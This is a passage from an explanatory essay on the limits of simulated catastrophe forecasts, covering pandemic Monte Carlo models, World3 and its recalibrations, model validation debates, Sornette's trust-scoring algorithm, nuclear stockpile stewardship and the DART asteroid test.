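# Forecasting catastrophes by simulation: what limits it and how to judge the result

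## What a simulated forecast of a catastrophe claims

A simulation is a computer model run forward in time to show how a system would behave under stated assumptions. Scientists, insurers and governments use simulations to estimate how likely global catastrophes are, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a failure of the food supply, and how they would unfold. They can estimate the likelihood of ordinary hazards more easily, by counting how often they have happened. But the worst catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply their probability, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute observed in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Nor can anyone stage a catastrophe to test a prediction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which surveyed 67 published claims about the likelihood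 of such hazards, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan making this point.

### From assumptions to a probability

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for epidemics in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They included pandemic influenza, new coronaviruses, and a group of deadly fevers such as Ebola, but left out deliberate release, laboratory accidents and pathogens unknown to science. They then set the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as how easily a virus passes from person to person. Nobody knows these numbers for a virus that has not yet appeared, so the team gave each one a probability distribution instead of a single value. For every simulated outbreak, the computer drew a value from each distribution, then spread the disease through linked populations until transmission stopped. The simulation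 also represented travel, medical technology and countermeasures.

The team repeated this until they had 100,000 simulated years, which they describe as 100,000 versions of "next year". They then counted the years in which a respiratory pandemic that kills at least 10 million people began. They put the annual probability at 4.2 percent, or roughly 4,200 of the 100,000 years. To calculate the probability of at least one such pandemic in *y* years, they use the standard formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*y*, where *p* is the annual probability. This turns 4.2 percent a year into 66 percent over 25 years. The formula holds only if the risk stays constant and the years are independent.

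Monte Carlo simulation draws random inputs and counts the results. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains that very rare events seldom appear in the runs, which is a serious weakness when forecasting catastrophes. An event with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 will appear about ten times in 100,000 simulated years, but chance could easily make it six or fifteen. Running more simulations reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption, which every run repeats. The confidence intervals that Madhav and colleagues publish cover only sampling error, as they acknowledge. They give no interval for their headline average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, because a narrow one would suggest a precision that they do not have.

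### The main kinds of model

Physical models, such as climate models, start from laws of nature. Their builders write laws such as the conservation of mass as equations, which a computer then solves approximately, as the National Research Council describes. Their advantage is that the laws still hold in conditions nobody has observed, though the approximations may not.

An epidemic model divides a population into groups, typically people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and moves them between groups at set rates. A small change in a parameter can greatly change the forecast. In Event 201, a pandemic exercise directed by Eric Toner of Johns Hopkins, each person with the imaginary virus infected 1.7 others on average, while the early figure for Covid-19 was 2 to 2.5, according to Nautilus. If the virus spreads unchecked from one case, the tenth round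 of infection produces about 200 new cases at 1.7 and about 9,500 at 2.5.

Agent-based models simulate many simplified individuals who follow rules and react to one another. Integrated world models use equations to link totals such as population, food and disease, without simulating individuals. *Simulating the end of the world* (Jehn, 2023) compares how the two would model a famine. In an agent-based model, each person searches for food, some fail, and the modeller looks at who has starved by the end. In a world model, a larger population reduces the food stock, disease reduces the population, and the modeller looks at the resulting totals. The best-known world model is World3, the basis of the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*.

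Engineers have a different tool for technical accidents, the fault tree. Its results circulate alongside simulated ones and raise the same doubts, although it is not strictly a simulation, because nothing runs forward in time. Nathaniel Cooke describes the method in an introduction to risk studies. The analyst starts from the failure of the whole system, works backwards to its immediate causes and then to the causes of those, and gives each a probability where possible. The analyst multiplies the probabilities if several things must all go wrong, and adds them if any one is enough, which is roughly correct when they are small. One published tree traces the ways in which the United States and Russia could start a nuclear war by mistake.

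A clear method with simple arithmetic can still produce almost any answer, because the inputs are hard to estimate. Beard and colleagues report on two estimates of the risk that influenza research might start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

### Could happen, would happen, probably will

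A simulated disaster can support three quite different claims, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

Event 201 claimed only that the pandemic it simulated could happen. Toner told Nautilus that the exercise's model was "relatively crude" and served only to start discussion, with very large error ranges as the exercise went on. Such a scenario can be very useful, because planners can use it to ask whether their hospitals would cope. But Event 201 did not estimate how likely its scenario was, and the arrival of Covid-19 soon afterwards does not make it a successful forecast.

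A simulated forecast can be a claim about what happens if certain assumptions hold. *The Limits to Growth* ran the World3 model under several scenarios, which differed in how many resources the world has and how humanity responds to scarcity. Each run shows where one set of assumptions leads. That claim can be correct even if the assumptions never come true.

Claiming "this has probability *p*" requires much more. The forecaster must say how likely each set of assumptions is, and must also believe that the model's structure is right, with no important process missing and no equation badly wrong. The second requirement is easy to overlook because it appears nowhere in the calculation. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that anyone who reads simulation frequencies as real-world probabilities implicitly makes an expert judgement that the model's structure is perfect.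 They call the imaginary world where that is true "model-land". Inside it, nobody can express the possibility of what they call a Big Surprise, an important event that the model cannot produce.

In the pandemic simulations of Madhav and colleagues, the 1.4 percent of respiratory outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 percent of all deaths. REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, reviewed an earlier version of the work in *When models and reality clash* (2024) and objected that the average depends mostly on hypothetical events never confirmed to have occurred. That objection is weak on its own, since a century of records would probably miss an event that comes once in 500 years. The group's stronger objection is that the model takes too little account of antibiotics, which can now treat the secondary bacterial infections that probably caused most deaths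 in the 1918 influenza. Madhav and colleagues do include medical technology in their model, so the dispute is over whether they represent it well enough, and running more simulations would not settle that.

### Checking a model

A simple example from the National Research Council illustrates the terms used in checking a model. Researchers want to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. Their model assumes only constant acceleration under gravity, *g*, so a fall from height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds. They treat *g* as unknown, except that it lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared.

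**Verification** means checking that the code solves the model's equations correctly. Here the researchers can compare the computer's answer with the formula. Most large models have no exact solution, so researchers use simpler test problems instead.

**Calibration** means adjusting the parameters until the output matches known data. For example, data from drops at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres narrow the range for *g*. A good match after calibration proves little by itself, because a model with enough parameters can fit almost any data. Jehn describes a model of the Roman Empire's rise and fall whose ten parameters were tuned by hand until the curves looked right against sparse historical data.

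**An out-of-sample test** compares a prediction with data not used to build or adjust the model. The researchers held back the data from the 60-metre drop, predicted the result, and found close agreement.

**Validation** means testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated use. According to the National Research Council, how much error is acceptable depends on what the model is for. A model may therefore be good enough for predicting one quantity and useless for another.

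The drop from 100 metres remains untested. The model ignores air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but would for a basketball. The council concedes that even in this simple case, confidence in the 100-metre figure is hard to quantify. Catastrophe forecasters face the same problem because they must extrapolate from smaller recorded events, just as the 100-metre prediction extrapolates from shorter drops.

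Thompson and Smith divide forecasting tasks into weather-like and climate-like ones. In a weather-like task, outcomes arrive soon and often, so forecasters can test the model repeatedly and learn when to trust it. In a climate-like task, outcomes come too late or too rarely for that, so forecasters must rely on how well the model reproduces the past and on expert judgement of its faults. A single model can serve both kinds of task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used expert judgement in this way when forecasting global temperature in 2100. Its models gave a 90 percent range, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it.

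A climate-like task does not always become weather-like with time. Jehn reports that a 2021 comparison of World3 with decades of new data found the model fairly accurate. But its scenarios barely diverge before the 2020s, so the data could not show which one the world is following.

### The running example

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A government commissions a pandemic simulation, and the modellers report an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for a pandemic worse than any on record. Economists value the loss from such a pandemic at $100 trillion. A preventive programme would cost $20 billion a year and would halve the probability.

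The probability, 1 in 10,000 a year, is deliberately low. The rarest events for which Madhav and colleagues tabulate death tolls are ten times as likely, at 1 in 1,000 a year. The cost is realistic. REPPARE cites one estimate of $20 billion to $50 billion a year for pandemic preparedness once the initial build-up is over, and another of about $31 billion.

If the simulated probability is right, the programme costs more than it saves. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Halving it saves $5 billion, but the programme costs $20 billion. If the true probability were 1 in 2,500, four times the simulated figure, the programme would break even, and at any higher probability it would save more than it costs. So the decision depends on whether the simulated probability could be too low by a factor of four, which can't be determined from the number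 of runs.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also ambiguous. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapon with a 10 percent chance of failure. This could mean that one weapon in ten comes off the production line faulty, or that there is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is mistaken, in which case every weapon fails. The pandemic figure could likewise mean a known chance of 1 in 10,000 each year. Or it could mean a 1 percent chance that nature can produce such a virus at all and, if it can, a 1 in 100 chance each year that it does. Both give 1 in 10,000 for next year, but research could show that the danger is a hundred times greater than the forecast, or that there is none, only in the second case.

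Someone who has to judge this forecast should put these questions to it, in this order:

1. How much of the model can anyone validate, when no pandemic of this size is on record?
2. Which experiments or smaller outbreaks can test its parts?
3. What did the modellers leave out, and how far could that move the 1 in 10,000?
4. Will publishing the forecast, or acting on it, change the probability of the pandemic?
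5. If people will act on it, how should the forecaster state it, and how can anyone score it afterwards?
6. Is the forecaster part of the system that it forecasts?
7. Will AI systems affect the outcome, and does the model represent them?
8. Given the answers, should the government spend the $20 billion?

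## Work out how much of the model can be validated

The government in the running example wants to know whether 1 in 10,000 a year is right, but it has no pandemic of that size to test the figure against. It can validate the simulation only against smaller outbreaks and ordinary years. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that such data can never show that a model of a natural system is true. Their examples come from groundwater and nuclear waste, but they present the argument as general. They use "verification" to mean proof that a model is true, not the usual check on the code.

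### Why a match with the data proves so little

The argument is that an if-then statement can be proved only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where nothing outside the stated terms matters. Natural systems are never closed. Suppose someone promises, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, and a visitor who finds nobody at home thinks the promise was false, then learns that the speaker's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, because it left out the circumstances that could override it.

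In a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes lists three ways in which a model stays open. The modellers may have left out something that matters, their equations only approximate the real processes, and their parameters may represent the real quantities badly. A failed prediction therefore shows that something is wrong without showing what. When Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun, astronomers looked for the small yearly shift in the stars' positions that his theory implied. They found none, and many rejected the theory. But the mistake was in a separate assumption, that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible.

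Different models can produce the same output, so a successful prediction may not show which model is right. Early in an epidemic, the speed of spread depends on the number of people an infected person meets each day multiplied by the chance of infection at each meeting. Ten meetings at 2 percent and two meetings at 10 percent both give 0.2 new infections a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But a lockdown that removes one meeting a day would cut transmission by a tenth in the first model and by half in the second. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data can reveal a parameter's value. They warn that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions beyond the data used to calibrate the model. One of their remedies is to measure something else, which here could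 mean surveying how many people a person meets.

Errors can also cancel each other out. A pandemic model that makes viruses too contagious and hospitals too effective could match the deaths in every past outbreak. But it would fail badly in a pandemic large enough to overwhelm the hospitals, which is the case the government cares about. Oreskes and colleagues stress that modellers often cannot tell when this has happened.

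Inferring that a model is true because its predictions succeed is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. If someone says they will stay home and work on a paper if it rains, a visitor who finds them doing so can't conclude that it is raining. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is the classic case. Oreskes points out that it predicted the planets' motions better than Copernicus's system did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later.

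Holding back some of the data for an out-of-sample test helps less than it should. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually fits the held-back data badly at first, and that the modellers then adjust the parameters again, which turns the test into more calibration. They call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five groundwater models, none of which had accurately predicted what researchers found when they checked years later. Such models typically fail because the modellers misunderstood the system or because the system changed. Oreskes adds that the unexpected changes often came from people, who pumped more water, irrigated fields or built towns.

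Adding processes to a model may make it more realistic, but it also makes the model harder to validate. Each new parameter needs its own evidence, and it becomes harder to tell whether a test of the whole model is informative. Oreskes calls this the complexity paradox, in which confidence in a model can grow while its predictions become less certain.

### World3 and fifty years of data

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, illustrates these difficulties. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington compared four of its scenarios with real data on ten variables, including population, food, pollution and industrial output. This is the 2021 comparison that Jehn reported as finding the model fairly accurate. Herrington counted how often each scenario came closest to the data while also falling within set margins of error.

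| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens later | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Also new social priorities | Stable population and welfare | 3 |

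The counts add up to more than ten because scenarios often tied. For 2020, the two best-fitting scenarios both put the population 5 percent below the real figure, though one ends in collapse and the other doesn't. The technology scenario counted as the best fit for human welfare only because its rate of change was within the permitted 50 percent of the data. It was off by 40 percent, while two other scenarios were off by 62 and 67 percent. Herrington notes that another year of data could change that result.

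The resource data could not distinguish business as usual from business as usual 2, even though the only difference between the scenarios is that the second has twice the resources. The comparison used the fraction of resources remaining since 1900, which follows the same curve in both. Fifty years of data therefore left open which of two quite different disasters the world was heading for, if either.

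Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, used the 1972 version of the model and found that business as usual was the closest match. Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* reported in 2012 that, in that run, growth falters after about 2015 and population peaks around 2030 at between seven and eight billion. The United Nations estimates that the population passed eight billion in November 2022, so the run's peak is too low, though its date may still prove right.

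*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) went further and adjusted the model, using a computer to vary 35 parameters to fit eight data series. This reduced the total error by 18 percent compared with business as usual, but food, resources and human welfare fitted worse, and the error for welfare doubled. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to about 15, which is arguably an improvement, but some of the other new values are hard to believe. The fraction of people taking part in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02. A share of people can't exceed one, so the parameter is probably compensating for an error elsewhere, which is an example of forced empirical adequacy.

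The recalibration also shows that more than one set of parameters can fit. When Nebel and colleagues started the search with twice the initial resources, it produced different values and a slightly smaller total error than the default start. Every version they tried still ended in overshoot and collapse, but all the versions share the same equations. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that World3's design leads every path based on growth to collapse. If so, the versions agree largely because of their shared equations, and their agreement is weak evidence about the world.

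The recalibrated model puts the collapse between 2024 and 2030. A guest blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, compared the model's industrial curve with motor-vehicle production and found that recent production does not follow the predicted slump. But one industry is weak evidence about the world economy. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, because resources and pollution, the two possible causes of the collapse, are the hardest variables to compare with data. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had the same difficulty in an earlier recalibration, *Understanding Global Systems Today*.

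A more serious limit is that Nebel and colleagues consider the model's connections valid only while the curves are still rising. A collapse would change social and economic relationships that World3 holds constant. So the data can test the model's account of growth but not the collapse it is famous for forecasting.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether World3 has already failed. Oreskes says it has, because it predicted severe shortages and soaring commodity prices by the end of the twentieth century, and most prices fell. Herrington calls the related claim that *The Limits to Growth* predicted resource depletion by 1990 a misconception, because every scenario turns down only after 2000. The original team also denied that its scenarios were predictions. That denial protects the model from refutation, but it weakens any claim that a good fit confirms it. Modellers who want credit for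 a success have to state beforehand which result would count as a failure.

### How many quiet years would be enough

The running example has a simpler problem than World3 because its main result is a frequency, which researchers could in principle check by counting events. If the event has an annual probability of *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the government wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the annual probability is at most 1 in 10,000. It needs enough quiet years that, if the probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be below 5 percent. Setting (1 − 0.0001)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* of about 30,000 years. As a rule of thumb, the number of quiet years required is three divided by the annual probability. One quiet century therefore rules out only probabilities above about 3 percent a year, which is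 300 times the forecast.

Choosing between two candidate annual probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, takes less time. A year without the event is slightly more likely under the lower probability, so each one shifts the odds towards it. After *n* such years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower probability is (0.9999/0.999)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(0.0009*n*), which reaches 20 to 1 after about 3,300 years.

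The government's decision depends on whether the annual probability is above or below 1 in 2,500, where the preventive programme breaks even. This threshold is closer than 1 in 1,000 to the forecast of 1 in 10,000, so the two are harder to tell apart. It would take about 10,000 years without a catastrophe to favour 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 2,500 by 20 to 1. A single century without one is weak evidence, because it has a 99 percent chance of happening at the lower probability and a 96 percent chance at the higher one.

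One pandemic would be far more informative than one quiet year. A pandemic is four times as likely with an annual risk of 1 in 2,500 as with one of 1 in 10,000, so seeing one would multiply the odds in favour of the higher risk by four. That would offset the evidence from about 4,600 quiet years.

These calculations assume that the risk is constant, which statisticians call stationarity, but it has changed. About 3,300 years ago the world had a small fraction of its present population and no aircraft, vaccines or intensive livestock farming. Thirty thousand years ago everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Crowding and travel have since made it easier for a virus to spread, while medicine has made many infections less deadly, and nobody can work out from first principles which effect is larger. Even a perfect record of the last 30,000 years would only give the average risk to people who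 lived very differently from us. No such record exists, because for most of that time nobody recorded epidemics.

Researchers can shorten the wait by testing against smaller outbreaks, which happen more often. But they then need a model to connect the small outbreaks to the large one, and that connection is what they set out to validate.

### Records kept by survivors

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe a further bias, which they call the anthropic shadow. Observers can find a catastrophe in their past only if it left observers, so records kept by survivors may understate how often the worst events happen.

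If a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of striking each of 1,000 inhabited planets, and killed every observer on 90 percent of the planets it struck, it would on average strike 100 planets and leave observers on 10 of them. Counting the 900 planets that escaped, 910 would still have observers, and only 10 of those would have a record of the catastrophe. If the survivors pooled their records, they would estimate the risk at 1.1 percent instead of 10 percent.

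Critics of the idea reply that survival is itself evidence. Suppose a planet's inhabitants thought they were equally likely to face a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of extinction, and then survived. Survival is 99 times as likely under the lower risk, so by ordinary reasoning the odds are now 99 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. The shadow appears only if they take their own existence for granted and learn nothing from it, which leaves the odds even. This is hard to defend, because if they had decided before the danger how to bet if they survived, they would have chosen 99 to 1, and surviving gives them no obvious reason to change their minds. Defenders of the shadow answer that nobody could have observed the other outcome, so observing this one should carry no weight. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the betting argument seems stronger.

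The bias is large only for events that kill nearly all observers or prevent them from evolving, and it does not affect some evidence at all. The Moon's craters, for example, record impacts in the Earth's neighbourhood whether or not anyone on Earth survived them. The bias hardly matters for the running example, because a pandemic that costs $100 trillion would still leave billions of people alive to record it. The short record is a much bigger problem for the government.

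### Good enough for a purpose

Many engineers accept most of this but think it matters less than Oreskes and colleagues suggest, because they don't see validation as a test of whether a model is true. In *Algorithm for Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues judge a model by its intended uses, as the National Research Council does. The bowling-ball model is false because it ignores air resistance, but it is good enough for a 60-metre drop.

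The argument from logic also applies too broadly. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, which makes quantum mechanics as unverifiable as a poor groundwater model. Yet almost any physicist would bet heavily on quantum mechanics in a new experiment. A standard that no theory can meet doesn't help anyone choose between models, or help a government decide whether to spend $20 billion.

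Sornette and colleagues compare the claim that validation is impossible with the result that the only way to predict many complex systems in full detail is to let them run. That result has had little effect on physics, because physicists rarely want the full detail. They worked out the laws of heat and of fluids by ignoring most of what individual molecules do. Statisticians have also used tests for decades that can reject a hypothesis but never prove it, and they still find them useful.

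This approach simplifies the government's question to whether the estimated probability is too low by at least a factor of four, which would change its decision. The government doesn't need a true model of pandemics or even an accurate probability.

### A running score for trust

Sornette and colleagues turned the idea of validation by degrees into an algorithm. It begins with a trust value, usually set at 1. The researchers then run a test and multiply the trust value by a number that depends on two ratings:

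- The fit compares how well the model explains the result with how well the alternatives could. They use 0.1 for a poor fit, 1 for a marginal one and 10 for a good one.
- The novelty measures how far the test explores something that earlier tests did not. They use 1 for a marginally useful test, 10 for a substantially new one and 100 for an important new one.

With *r* for the fit and *c* for the novelty, the multiplier in their worked examples is [tanh(*r* + 1/*c*) / tanh(1 + 1/*c*)]⁴. Here tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. The formula gives these values:

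| Novelty | Poor fit | Marginal fit | Good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.0037 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 1 | 2.9 |

The new trust value becomes the starting point for the next test. A single success can multiply trust by at most about 3, but one important failure can divide it by more than 2,000. Sornette and colleagues chose this asymmetry because a reputation takes a long time to earn and can disappear at once.

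Sornette and colleagues tried the method on a simple computer model of earthquakes. The model reproduced the way small earthquakes outnumber large ones, so they multiplied their trust in it by 2.4. They multiplied it by 2.9 because the model produced foreshocks and aftershocks at all, which had been a surprise in a model of this kind, but by only 0.47 for their timing. The number and location of aftershocks each added a factor of 2.4, and another test was neutral, which brought trust to 18.8. But the model's earthquakes don't cluster along faults as real ones do. The researchers rated this as an important test with a poor fit, and trust fell to 0.0075. They concluded that the model can illustrate some statistical patterns but can't realistically predict earthquakes.

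The same procedure gives quantum mechanics a trust value of about 1,400 after seven successful tests. A Los Alamos code for simulating shock waves in gases reached 6.5, partly because it predicted a structure that earlier experiments had missed and better imaging later revealed. Sornette and colleagues call 6.5 a significant gain but not yet a compelling validation.

The weak point is the novelty rating, which they admit rests mainly on expert judgement. If an expert gave the fault test a novelty of 10, the earthquake model would finish at 0.07 and still fail, but with a novelty of 1 it would finish at about 9 and look rather good. They reject the rating of 1, which is reasonable only because seismologists already know that faults are central to earthquakes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a pandemic that has never happened.

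In the running example, a quiet century is an almost neutral test under the algorithm, because it is nearly as likely whichever of the rival probabilities is right. Successful predictions of smaller outbreaks would raise trust, especially if the outbreaks differed from those used in calibration. But Sornette and colleagues make clear that trust is not a probability, and their method cannot turn a score of 18.8 into a margin of error. Even if the model passed many good tests, the government might still not know whether 1 in 10,000 was too low by a factor of four.

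### What the two sides still dispute

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Oreskes and colleagues accept that confirmation comes in degrees, and that a model becomes more credible as its successes grow in number and variety. The novelty rating is meant to measure something similar. Neither side thinks a model can be proved true, and both give great weight to a model's failures.

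Oreskes and colleagues object to the word "validated" because it suggests a yes-or-no verdict, encourages modellers to look for a yes, and sounds to the public like a guarantee. They prefer to describe a model's performance as excellent, good, fair or poor. They praise a group of hydrologists who claimed only "engineering confidence", but expect the public to react quite differently to that phrase. The objection is about communication, and modellers can largely meet it by saying what they tested and how well the model performed.

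Deciding who should set the standard of adequacy is harder. The team assessing Yucca Mountain asked only that its models be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues reply that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also worry that modellers will relax a standard when their model can't meet it. The running example partly avoids this problem because its threshold of 1 in 2,500 comes from the costs and losses, not from the modellers. However, the threshold is only as reliable as the economists' figure of $100 trillion.

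For catastrophe forecasts, the most important disagreement is about extrapolation. Sornette and colleagues hope that enough varied tests can justify using a model beyond the conditions it was tested in, though they call the relevance of such tests a fundamental problem. Oreskes thinks that long-range forecasts are likely to be wrong, and that modellers should offer "what if" scenarios instead. She points out that weather forecasters became accurate by correcting failed predictions, and that the United States National Weather Service alone makes about 10 million forecasts a year. Weather is as open a system as any, so this record counts against the idea that open systems can't be predicted reliably. But forecasting a great pandemic is more like forecasting climate than weather, and modellers can learn from failed forecasts only about the parts of their model that smaller events test.

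## Test the parts by experiment

Researchers can't stage the pandemic in the running example, but they can stage or observe parts of it. They can measure how long a virus survives in room air, or watch how a city's hospitals cope with a bad influenza season. These are surrogate tests, which use experiments or natural events to test part of a catastrophe model without the catastrophe. The difficulty is combining the tested parts into a forecast of the whole.

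### The validation hierarchy

Engineers who simulate aircraft, reactors and weapons often can't test the complete system either. Instead, they usually divide the system into four levels and compare the model with experiments at each. This method is called the validation hierarchy, and William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano of Sandia National Laboratories helped to develop it. The last column below lists possible levels for a pandemic model.

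| Level | What the test covers | Quality of the data | Pandemic equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single process | One physical effect, in simple apparatus built for the purpose | Researchers measure every important input | How long a virus survives in the air |
| Component | Two or three effects together, in simplified hardware | They measure most inputs | Spread within households |
| Subsystem | Three or more effects, in real hardware | They measure some inputs | One city's outbreak and its hospitals |
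| Whole system | Everything at once, in real conditions | They measure few inputs, often with unknown error | The pandemic itself |

The data get worse as the tests become more realistic. In a laboratory, researchers can isolate one process, measure everything that affects it and ask another laboratory to repeat the work. Engineers testing a complete aircraft have to keep to a schedule and a budget, and they mainly want to know whether the aircraft performs well. They may never record the conditions a modeller would need to simulate the flight.

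Experimenters design some tests purely to find out how well a model predicts. They plan these tests with the modellers and use the model to decide where to put the instruments. But the modellers have to commit to a prediction before they see the result, or the test becomes calibration.

Accurate predictions at one level mainly support the model at the levels next to it. Good predictions for households are some evidence that the model works for a city, but very little evidence that it works for the world. Engineers call extending results from the lower levels to the whole system "rolling up", and Hills (2013), in *The Validation Hierarchy and Challenges in Rolling Up Validation Results*, treated it as a problem that Sandia still faced.

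It is hard partly because small errors multiply. Suppose the modellers get their 1 in 10,000 by multiplying four numbers: how often a new virus infects people, the chance that it spreads between them, the chance that containment fails, and the chance that the virus is deadly enough to cause the worst pandemic on record. If experiments pin down each number to within a factor of 1.5, the product could still be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five, which is more than the factor of four that would change the government's decision. The errors would all have to point the same way to do this. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the product would more typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

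Parts can also behave differently together than they do alone. In a local outbreak, a hospital can borrow staff, send patients to the next city and order more oxygen. In a global pandemic, the next city's hospitals are full too, and every hospital is ordering oxygen at once. A test of a single city would not show how many people die from these shortages.

An aircraft manufacturer discovers such interactions when it eventually flies the aircraft. A catastrophe modeller never reaches the top row of the table, so anything that happens only at that level stays untested. How much stays untested depends on how close to the top row the available tests are.

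### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

Weapons scientists have an unusually small gap between what has been tested and what they need to predict. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last of them in September 1992. Its laboratories have since relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines simulation with inspections of stored weapons and experiments on their parts. The main prediction is that a weapon of a tested design still works after decades in storage. Each year the directors of the laboratories report whether they need an explosive test to be confident of this, and they have not yet asked for one.

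The experiments closest to a real nuclear detonation take place in tunnels under the Nevada desert. Scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium in an arrangement that can't sustain a chain reaction, then compare the metal's movement with the code's prediction. These subcritical experiments use the real material, but they can test only the first moments of a detonation, before the chain reaction begins.

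Other experiments test how weapons age. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and officials once put the minimum life of a weapon's plutonium core at 45 to 60 years. The laboratories mixed a faster-decaying form of plutonium into samples, which caused decades' worth of damage in a few years. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed this work and concluded that most types of core would last more than a century. No core is old enough to check this directly, and the samples may have aged somewhat differently from real cores.

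The National Ignition Facility in California shows that a simulation of a whole system can be badly wrong even when the individual processes are well studied. The facility fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule to produce nuclear fusion, partly to test simulations of nuclear weapons. Simulations had led its scientists to expect ignition, meaning more energy from the fusion than the lasers delivered, by 2012. They didn't achieve it until December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The real capsules had compressed less evenly and reached lower pressures than the simulated ones. The scientists could correct this because they were able to keep testing the whole system for another ten years, which catastrophe modellers cannot do.

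Modellers in stockpile stewardship also have records of past test explosions, which provide data from the top level of the hierarchy. They can check whether their codes reproduce these tests. They extrapolate from a weapon that worked to the same weapon with older parts, and would have to extrapolate further for a new design.

In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret explosive test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that monitors the international test ban said its sensors had not detected an event consistent with such a test.

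Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States must test new weapons in the real world and not only with computer models. But one or two explosions would add little evidence about reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon works at least 99 percent of the time, scientists would need about 300 successes in a row. A single test could still expose a serious fault, especially in a new design. The technical case for resuming tests therefore depends mostly on whether the United States wants new designs, since past tests cover the existing ones best. Opponents of resuming tests argue that China, which has acknowledged only 45 tests, would learn more from a return to testing than the United States would.

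### Pushing an asteroid

Planetary defence is one of the few fields where researchers have tested a response to a possible catastrophe at close to full scale. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed DART, a spacecraft weighing about half a tonne, into the asteroid Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Neither threatens the Earth. NASA wanted to know how much a collision would change the asteroid's path.

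The important quantity is the momentum enhancement factor, β. For a head-on collision it is roughly

β = *M*Δ*v* / (*mU*)

where *M* is the asteroid's mass, Δ*v* is its change in speed, and *m* and *U* are the spacecraft's mass and speed. If the asteroid simply absorbed the spacecraft, β would be 1. But an impact also throws rock backwards, and the recoil pushes the asteroid further. At a β of 4, the same spacecraft delivers four times the push that it would at 1, so it could deflect the same asteroid with much less warning.

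*Effects of impact and target parameters* (Stickle, DeCoster and colleagues, 2022) summarises the simulations run before the impact. The researchers knew the spacecraft's properties precisely but had little idea what Dimorphos was made of, so they simulated many possible targets, varying properties such as strength and porosity. They predicted a β between 1 and 5. They expected the impact to change the time Dimorphos takes to circle Didymos by more than ten minutes, while the mission required a change of only 73 seconds.

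The impact shortened the orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) calls the change much greater than predicted, but the European Space Agency's *Glimpses of Hera's target asteroids inspire new science* (2024) puts it at the upper end of the predictions. ESA's description is fairer, because the simulations had included a push of this size.

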